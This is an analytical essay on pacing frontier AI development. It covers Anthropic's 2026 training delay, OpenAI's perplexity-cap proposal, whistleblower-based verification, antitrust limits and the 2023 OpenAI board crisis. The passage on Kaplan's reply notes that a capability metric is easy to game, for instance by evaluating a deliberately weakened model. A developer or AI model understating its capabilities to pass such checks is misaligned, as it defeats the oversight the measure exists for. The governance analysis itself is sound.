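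He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. They make up about 2 per cent of the staff LinkedIn listed for Anthropic in July, but a larger share of the people who make its models more capable.

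This is the clearest case of measurable restraint after the September essay, but it is modest. Customers can still use all the existing models. Large projects also often start late for ordinary reasons, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives January as the earliest date, so the delay could turn out longer.

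Delaying pretraining slows a lab less if most of its progress comes from other work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. If so, reassigning the researchers who look for better algorithms may slow Anthropic more than the delay does.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The effect depends on how much each advance relies on the one before. If a lab makes an improvement every 28 days and each builds on the last, adding 14 days to each cuts the number from about 13 a year to about 9. If the improvements are independent and researchers work on many at once, every result arrives two weeks late but the lab produces as many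 as before. AI that improves its own successor is closer to the first case, which is a good reason to apply a waiting period to it. Anthropic also wants a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on self-improvement. If each step had to wait 90 days, the lab in the first case would make about three improvements a year.

The nearest equivalent at another lab is OpenAI's decision to slow Astra, which it announced in August, before Coxon resigned. The decision is evidence that a lab may slow down over a specific danger, but not that the resignation led to restraint.

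### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed their own plan, in which labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

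A limit like this needs a number that every lab can calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one quarter, the perplexity falls to 4. An agreement could bar each lab from training a model whose perplexity on a chosen set of texts falls below some value until the lab has shown that certain safeguards work.

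Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A lab at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models in the ways that worry people most. A lab could also make a capable model look weaker, for instance by testing a version that spreads its predictions over more words than necessary.

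The exchange did not slow any lab down, but it moved the labs closer to something they could agree on. In September their leaders had agreed on a direction. By early December two of the industry's fiercest competitors were arguing in public about what to measure, and one had released data to support its side. The labs would need to have this kind of argument to reach an agreement on pace, and it is easier to have before they sign anything.

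### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who had worked in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote late on 12 September, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

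A leading company has something to gain from a general slowdown. If a rival is three months behind Anthropic at the current speed and every lab halves its speed, the rival will take six months to reach Anthropic's current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

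The details of Amodei's proposed law fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should usually be free to go further, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted to capture regulation would probably ask instead for a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits if it complied. Strict rules can still hurt small competitors more than large ones, so Palihapitiya's worry about concentration remains.

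Anthropic also met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its training run without a law. That would not satisfy Karpf, who wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". OpenAI, by contrast, had postponed its own share sale, and Altman gave safety work as a reason. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raised $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, and announced the training delay 11 days later. Announcing the delay before the IPO might have cost the company more, and would have been better evidence that it put safety first.

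Karpf argues more broadly that even if Amodei is sincere, a chief executive's moral concerns and financial interests can't be made to coincide, so the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself. He adds that supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The argument is strong, and Amodei partly accepts it, since he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. Until they do, an employee or evaluator who finds a breach can embarrass the lab but has no power to stop it.

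Mowshowitz raises a different problem with the idea of a race to the top. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then the industry moves faster and adopts standards that won't protect it.

### The lead over China

Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, since no Chinese lab had shown any wish to stop. Amodei's plan takes this into account. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that slowing further would let Chinese projects that aren't slowing down pull ahead.

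Suppose American labs are *L* months ahead and then slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while Chinese labs continue at that former speed. After *T* months the lead is

*L* − (1 − *s*)*T*.

If American labs have a six-month lead and work at half speed, the lead lasts a year. If every American lab stopped completely for six weeks, that would use up a quarter of the six-month lead. Anthropic's delay uses less because it affects one training run at one company.

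By the same reasoning, Amodei's second step can achieve only a limited delay without the third. If American labs delay reaching a dangerous level of capability by a year, they still reach it before China only if their lead was longer than a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, democracies acting alone could safely gain less than six months, and the rest would have to come from a deal with China or from measures that slowed Chinese labs.

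Amodei wants both. On the day the first essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the second essay endorses bills with similar aims. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Chinese progress may also depend partly on copying American models. In that case, Chinese labs would slow down somewhat when American labs did, and the lead would last longer than the formula implies.

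But chip controls could make a deal harder to reach. China has less reason to slow down alongside a country that is trying to keep it behind, and it may suspect that a proposed slowdown has the same purpose. Neither government would want to rely on the other's promises. The incident hotline lets each warn the other when something goes wrong, but neither can use it to check whether the other country's labs have slowed down.

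## Whether possible informers make agreements between labs easier to keep

Governments and labs that can't rely on each other's promises need a way to check them. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show which model is training inside it. Some employees do know, and any of them might report it. Beri and Baker argue that a whistleblower programme could therefore support an international AI agreement, because a party that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Employees could then help an agreement last even if none of them made a report.

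### How many people share the secret

Suppose *n* employees know that their lab is breaking an agreement, and each independently reports it with probability *q*. As with the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1 per cent, a breach known to 200 people comes out 87 per cent of the time, and one known to 20 people comes out 18 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true value of *q* at any lab.

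Let *G* be what the lab gains if the breach stays hidden, and *L* what it loses if the breach comes out. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*, so it stops paying once

*P* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the lab would lose twice as much from exposure as it stood to gain from a breach, *P* has to exceed one third to deter it. With *q* at 1 per cent, that takes 41 insiders, so 200 are easily enough but 20 are not. If the lab would lose only a tenth of what it stood to gain, *P* has to exceed 91 per cent, and even 200 insiders are too few. The loss may be nearly that small under a purely voluntary agreement, unless rivals respond to a breach by racing again.

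The formula again assumes that employees decide independently. Suppose instead that half the time all employees think the breach is justified, perhaps because they believe a rival cheated first, and none would report it. The other half of the time, each would report it with probability 2 per cent. Each employee's average probability of reporting is still 1 per cent, but 200 insiders now expose the breach only 49 per cent of the time, and adding more employees can't raise that above 50 per cent.

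A report also has to come in time. In the 19 of Beri and Baker's 30 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and in roughly a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the full sample told someone within a year of learning of the wrongdoing, so much of the delay probably came before they knew or after their first report.

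If every hidden breach had the same chance of coming to light each month, and half came to light within three years, only about 11 per cent would come to light in the first six months. A lab that wanted a six-month head start might well take that risk. The true figure could be lower, because the sample leaves out wrongdoing that was never exposed.

### False alarms

Employees can also be wrong. An engineer might see thousands of chips at work on a large training run and not know that inspectors had approved it. If each of 200 employees at an honest lab independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, there is about a 33 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

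Suppose also that a rival initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lab is cheating. The table shows what the rival should conclude from each piece of news, again with invented numbers. The last row assumes that an inspector confirms 90 per cent of real breaches and 5 per cent of false allegations.

| What the rival learns | Chance of cheating, 200 insiders | Chance of cheating, 20 insiders |
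|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| Nobody has reported a breach | 2% | 9% |
| At least one person has reported a breach | 23% | 34% |
| An inspector has confirmed a report | 84% | 90% |

With 200 insiders, a single report is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. If a second person reports independently, the probability that the lab is cheating rises to 52 per cent, but two people come forward in only 60 per cent of breaches. Inspection works better than waiting for a second report. It catches 78 per cent of breaches overall, and an honest lab ends up with a confirmed accusation less than 2 per cent of the time.

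A single unverified report of cheating can end an agreement. After one report, the rival is still 77 per cent confident that the lab is keeping its word. In an assurance problem where holding back makes sense above 50 per cent confidence, the rival should keep holding back. But if holding back alone would hurt a lab so much that it needs to be 80 per cent confident, the rival should start racing, even though the accusation is probably false.

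If employees are free to speak, their silence reassures a rival that the lab is complying, especially when many of them would know about a breach. Silence raises the rival's confidence from 90 to 98 per cent when 200 people would know, but only to 91 per cent when 20 would. A lab that wants rivals to trust it therefore has a reason to let many employees see whether it is complying.

### What verification proposals ask of employees

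Several plans for checking compliance with international AI agreements rely partly on whistleblowers. The plans mostly concern agreements between states, but employees of AI companies would do much of the reporting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or needs more testing, so the methods that depend on people could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible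 within a year.

A frontier model usually takes hundreds of people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, of whom 85 were core contributors, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each core contributor to GPT-4 independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be 57 per cent. With all 287 contributors, it would be 94 per cent. The lists also leave out suppliers and the people who build and guard data centres, who might notice undeclared chips. But a contributor to a model may know nothing about a particular breach, especially if the lab compartmentalises information.

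Besides punishing informers, a government that wanted to hide a breach could film them at work, tamper with their computers and block their messages, so a secure website would not be enough. Baker and colleagues propose that the country under inspection regularly send the relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not give an informer away.

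At the building, an employee could check her employer's declarations against what she knows. The employer would load a computer with information such as its training code and its records of how much computing power each project used. She would read the parts relevant to her work while a representative of each side supervised from where neither could see the screen. The inspectors would not see the code, but they would take a hash, a short digital fingerprint, to confirm that these declarations matched the ones the employer had made elsewhere. An employee who knew of no secret project might still notice that the model in the file was much smaller than the one she had worked on.

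The employer might send impostors or leave out people who knew too much. Inspectors could check publications and social media for researchers missing from the group, and could test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required. Anyone in the group could also reveal the deception. To discourage invented accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when someone can independently confirm a report. Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, so that inspectors could not use the visits to collect trade secrets.

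*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers a much narrower channel. In its extreme form, each visitor to a neutral building would give a single yes or no, and both sides would see only the combined result. This would protect secrets and make informers hard to identify. If that result were a total, it would also show whether one person or ten had reported a breach, but not where inspectors should look.

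Harack and colleagues think a determined state could defeat even this system. It could keep forbidden work away from everyone in the programme, assign that work only to loyal people, or privately threaten workers' families. Inspectors would struggle to rule these things out, because even a state that shows them what a known team is doing can't easily show that no secret team exists. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

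American and British labs are somewhere in between. They guard their secrets closely, but their employees can resign, hire a lawyer or call a journalist. Employees would be much less free to do so if the most advanced work moved into classified government programmes.

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer. Informers would matter most for finding small hidden sites. The treaty would require countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips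 is easy to find, but a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

The treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. It would cancel any contract term that limited protected disclosures, forbid retaliation (including cancelling a visa) and offer asylum. A government that mistreated a whistleblower would break the treaty. Scher and colleagues contrast this with nuclear inspections, where the international rules do not protect informants from their own governments. They are more cautious about paying whistleblowers, because countries might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

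A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, in which one country demands to visit a suspected site in another. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would have more than 20 such visits a year. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. According to Scher and colleagues, the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection prompted by a tip about a secret project in its own labs.

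False reports would be more dangerous under this treaty than under a voluntary agreement, because a convincing one could help start a war. As a last resort, the treaty would let a country sabotage or attack another country's AI facilities if there was credible evidence that they were being used to develop superintelligence.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a hard test of whether informers can expose a breach. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which officially did civilian biotechnology and secretly helped to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention did not provide for inspectors, so other countries depended on intelligence work and on people willing to talk.

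Western governments did have some evidence. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to expose the organisation. He defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

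Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its height. If only 3,000 of them understood its real purpose, one major disclosure in 15 years would mean that each had roughly a 1 in 45,000 chance of exposing it in any year. Had that chance been 1 per cent, exposure in the first year would have been almost certain. A large staff is little protection against cheating if a state can push this chance, *q*, close to zero.

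The Soviet state discouraged staff from informing by rarely letting them travel abroad, keeping their relatives within its reach, and making treason punishable by death. Many scientists also believed that the Americans had a secret programme of their own. Alibek wrote that he had believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that the United States had given up its biological weapons. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards. This is one man's account, but it suggests that a country can make its rival's employees more willing to inform by showing them that it is keeping the agreement.

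Pasechnik's disclosure did not stop the programme at once. The American and British governments raised it privately with Soviet leaders in 1990. Staff then had months to hide evidence before American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. A similar delay of two or three years would make an informer almost useless to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

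### When informers expose the agreement itself

Informers can also break up cooperation, as when members of an illegal cartel report each other. Many competition authorities encourage this with a leniency policy, which gives companies that report their own cartel full immunity or a smaller fine. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues describe research showing that such policies deter cartels and create distrust within existing ones.

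This effect is hard to measure in real markets because the authorities never learn of successful cartels. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, studied cartels in a laboratory. Participants played competing firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products and could form cartels. They did not know when the game would end, so there was no obvious last round in which to cheat without consequences. *Fines, Leniency, Rewards and Organized Crime*, an earlier account of the research, explains that the experimenters varied the size of the fine and the chance that a cartel would be caught.

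| Rules of the game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fines without leniency | Fewer cartels formed, but cartel prices rose |
| Leniency for those who reported | Deterrence was stronger, but surviving cartels were more stable |
| Rewards for those who reported | Prices fell to the competitive level |

Fines alone raised cartel prices because members used them to punish each other. A participant whose partner had undercut the agreed price could report the cartel, accepting a fine so that the partner would be fined too. The threat of exposure helped hold some cartels together.

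*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) looked more closely at why leniency works. When the first member to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering them on their own. Participants mainly feared that a partner would betray them. Without leniency, the chance of outside detection mattered more.

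A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a cartel is worth *V* to each member if it survives, the fine is *F*, and a member thinks its partner will report with probability *r*. Staying silent is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rF* on average. If reporting first brings immunity but ends the cartel, it is worth nothing, so reporting is better once

*r* > *V*/(*V* + *F*).

If *V* and *F* are both 100, a member should report when it thinks betrayal is more likely than not. If the fine, *F*, rises to 900 and *V* stays at 100, a 10 per cent chance of betrayal is enough. A large fine therefore makes each member more dangerous to the others, even if no one is investigating them.

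The experiments are only indirect evidence about lab employees. The informers in them were the players who set prices and earned the profits, whereas a researcher gets little of what a lab gains from a secret deal and may lose a career by exposing it. The results suggest that rewards can matter a great deal. A pacing agreement might become stronger if an authority paid people to report breaches of it, but rewards for reporting the agreement itself would probably destroy it.

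### Whether labs may lawfully agree to slow down

An agreed slowdown could count as a cartel under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule agreements to limit output illegal without considering their benefits. Labs that agreed to delay their next models would be limiting what customers could buy. A company that violates the act can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

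The labs would argue that a slowdown is a safety measure. A court might accept that argument for a common testing standard that left each lab free to compete, but an agreed delay would be harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and only Congress can make an exception.

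European law forbids agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows some exceptions when consumers share the benefits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler received immunity from a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that reduced harm, labs would be holding back one they thought dangerous. But the case shows that companies can break competition law by slowing a technology without fixing any prices, and that one of them may then report the others.

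Employees could report a secret pact too. If 100 people at two labs knew about it and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would. Since 2020, federal law has protected employees and contractors who report criminal antitrust offences. In 2025 the Justice Department began offering whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of criminal antitrust fines of at least $1 million, if the offence affected the US Postal Service. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret cartels, so someone who reported a publicly announced slowdown would be unlikely to receive a reward.

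Each lab can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Labs can also lobby together for a law that applies to all of them, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government. The legal risk begins when one lab tells another that it will wait if the other does. That promise is the obvious way to solve an assurance problem, but it is also the kind of evidence a prosecutor would use to prove an illegal agreement.

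In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked governments to help with the antitrust problem, but by early December Congress had not passed a law to fix it. The White House accord can't change the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful. The labs had made no binding agreement on pace, so no court had had to decide whether one would be legal.

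The government may already have a way to approve an agreement between labs. The Defense Production Act lets it authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. They may not be able to use it to slow AI development, since the act's main purpose is to increase production. Labs could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

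Labs could avoid much of the danger from informers by publishing any agreement and getting the government's approval first. Employees would then have no secret pact to expose, and could still report breaches.

### Embedded evaluators

A lab can also invite outsiders to look for breaches. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

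| | An employee who might report | METR's staff at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the job requires | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Independence | Depends on the lab for salary and shares | Work for an outside nonprofit | Work for outside organisations |
| Freedom to publish | Little freedom to publish confidential information | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

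Evaluators have an easier job than informers in several ways. Looking for problems is their task, so they don't need to overcome loyalty to colleagues or risk their savings to report one. They can also check a suspicion against the lab's records before making it public, which should mean fewer false alarms. But there are few evaluators, and they depend on the lab for access. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

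Limits on publication matter less if rivals only need to know whether a lab kept its promise, because evaluators could report that without revealing how the lab trains its models. A delay could do more damage. If a cheating lab hoped to gain a six-month lead, a three-month wait for the evaluators' report would let it gain half of that lead before its rivals could respond.

Evaluators or informers alone would probably miss some breaches. Suppose evaluators can see half of the places where a breach might happen and would notice 90 per cent of the breaches there, so that they find 45 per cent of all breaches. If 20 employees also knew about a given breach, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery would rise to 55 per cent. The gain could be larger if employees told the evaluators where to look.

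The law does little to encourage employees and evaluators to talk to each other. California's SB 53 does not protect the evaluators, and it leaves them off the list of people to whom covered employees can report a danger. Labs could fill part of this gap by promising in employment contracts not to punish anyone for talking to the evaluators, and by promising the evaluators that they won't lose access for reporting a breach.

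METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is an unusual advantage. If its agreements with them allowed, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing technical secrets. Each company would still have to trust METR's judgment and believe that its staff had seen enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would rely less on that trust, because the United States and China would each supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. An auditor from a rival country would have little reason to overlook a breach, but good reason to steal the lab's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead chosen organisations they are willing to let in, which makes access easier to grant but may make a clean report less convincing to a suspicious rival.

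## How labs respond to the risk of dissent: secrecy, hiring and trust

Outside evaluators depend on employees who know about a problem and dare to mention it. A lab that fears leaks or revolts may end up with fewer such employees, because it can restrict what staff see, search their messages, avoid hiring people with strong views on safety, and put less in writing. Labs also guard against spies and competitors, so it is often unclear how much these measures are a response to dissent. But OpenAI's leaders had good reason to fear their own colleagues after November 2023.

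### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, worked for Altman but was also one of the six directors, so he could vote to remove him.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he thought it impossible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. He took his concerns to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

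| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The four directors remove Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, whom they remove as chairman, resigns |
| Weekend of 18–19 November | Directors discuss a merger with Anthropic, then name Emmett Shear as interim chief executive |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces jobs for Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them |
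| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI agrees to bring Altman back under a new board |

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that the directors' conduct showed that they lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to remove Altman, and said he "deeply regrets" his part in the removal, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, but D'Angelo kept his.

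The number of signatures probably overstates how many employees wanted Altman back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had faced pressure to do so. If 99 per cent of Altman's supporters and 90 per cent of everyone else signed, a total of 97 per cent would mean that about 78 per cent of employees supported him. Platformer pointed out that employees also had money at stake, since a more commercial OpenAI would make their equity worth millions.

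The directors later said more about why they fired Altman. In a 2024 interview, Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

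Sutskever said in a deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not checked her accounts with the other people mentioned in them, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Reuters' later *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes the memo sound more thorough than his deposition does. Because the directors relied so heavily on one person's accounts, their agreement gave them little protection against the unilateralist's curse.

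Secrecy also left the directors without allies. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he could hardly have asked them without alerting Altman. After dismissing Altman, the board gave employees almost no details, so they had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

Employee power can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. In the OpenAI crisis, staff used their power to defend the chief executive, Altman, and drive out most of the directors who had tried to hold him to account. The crisis was not simply a contest between caution and speed, however. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's later investigation, according to OpenAI's summary, found the same.

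Rival labs had reason to trust OpenAI's formal safeguards less after this. If its board had promised them that it would halt a dangerous training run, the staff could have defeated the order by moving to Microsoft and continuing the run there. The merger talks with Anthropic had the same weakness. A merger would have combined two competitors under Anthropic's leaders, but OpenAI's employees might well have refused to work for the new company. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. An agreement between labs needs support from enough of the staff who would carry it out, and OpenAI's directors had not tried to win that support.

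### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, five months after the crisis. He had worked on the Superalignment team, and Woo and Palazzolo of The Information described him as an ally of Sutskever. The company also fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and accused both of leaking.

The dispute began when Aschenbrenner sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. In early 2023 a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stolen details of its technology. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no links to a foreign government (The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024)).

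He told Patel that the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. Months later, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI then searched his files and found a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed a sensitive detail first and that colleagues shared safety ideas this way all the time. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said the company also told him it would not have fired him without the earlier warning over the memo.

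OpenAI gave the leak as its reason. A spokesperson said that the security concerns the researcher had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his account of how he left (Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document, but not on whether his memo turned a minor offence into a dismissal. He gave up close to $1 million in equity because he would not sign an exit agreement, so he probably believed what he said. But he also had a reputation to protect, since he started a hedge fund soon afterwards. Some former colleagues told Goldman that he was abrasive, and two said they had heard him casually reveal how many AI chips OpenAI had. He denies revealing this, and it played no part in the dismissal. Some employees had raised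 security concerns similar to his even before the launch of ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The written warning and the company's notes from the final meeting would be the best evidence of why he was dismissed.

If his account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for telling the board about a danger, a step that most advice on whistleblowing recommends before going public. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the case could discourage researchers from sharing safety ideas with outsiders. They might be fired six months later for sharing a document that seems harmless today, so the safest response is to stop sending drafts to colleagues at other labs. Nobody has measured how many researchers reacted this way.

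OpenAI parted ways with three more researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three worked on safety, and Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the case raised questions about independent testing. Even when a lab has a legitimate secret to protect, it can frighten the researchers who work most closely with outside testers.

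### Restricted access and the search for leakers

Compartmentalisation means giving each employee access only to the information their task needs. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system after some staff found it almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. In 2025 the company again tightened controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) linked these changes to suspected espionage by Chinese competitors, not to dissent.

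Other labs became more guarded too. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its most capable model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying publication of strategically important generative AI research by six months. Meta fired about 20 people for leaking in February 2025. Only Meta's action was clearly aimed at disclosures by its own employees, and those leaks did not mainly concern safety.

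Restricting access can keep researchers from noticing a danger even when they are looking for one. Suppose a problem is obvious only to someone who knows about two projects, such as a new training method on one team and a strange test result on another. If each of 100 researchers can see a random half of the lab's projects, about 25 of them will know about both. If each can see only a twentieth, there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody will know about both. Cutting each researcher's access to a tenth cuts the expected number who know about both to a hundredth.

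The evidence that this has happened at a frontier lab is anecdotal. The complaints about o1 show that secrecy made work harder, but not that it caused anyone to miss a danger. The benefits of secrecy are easier to see, because a thief who copies a model's weights is not bound by any agreement the lab has made about their use. Aschenbrenner himself wanted much stronger security. A lab can avoid some of the conflict by restricting access to its weights and training methods while letting all its researchers read the results of safety tests.

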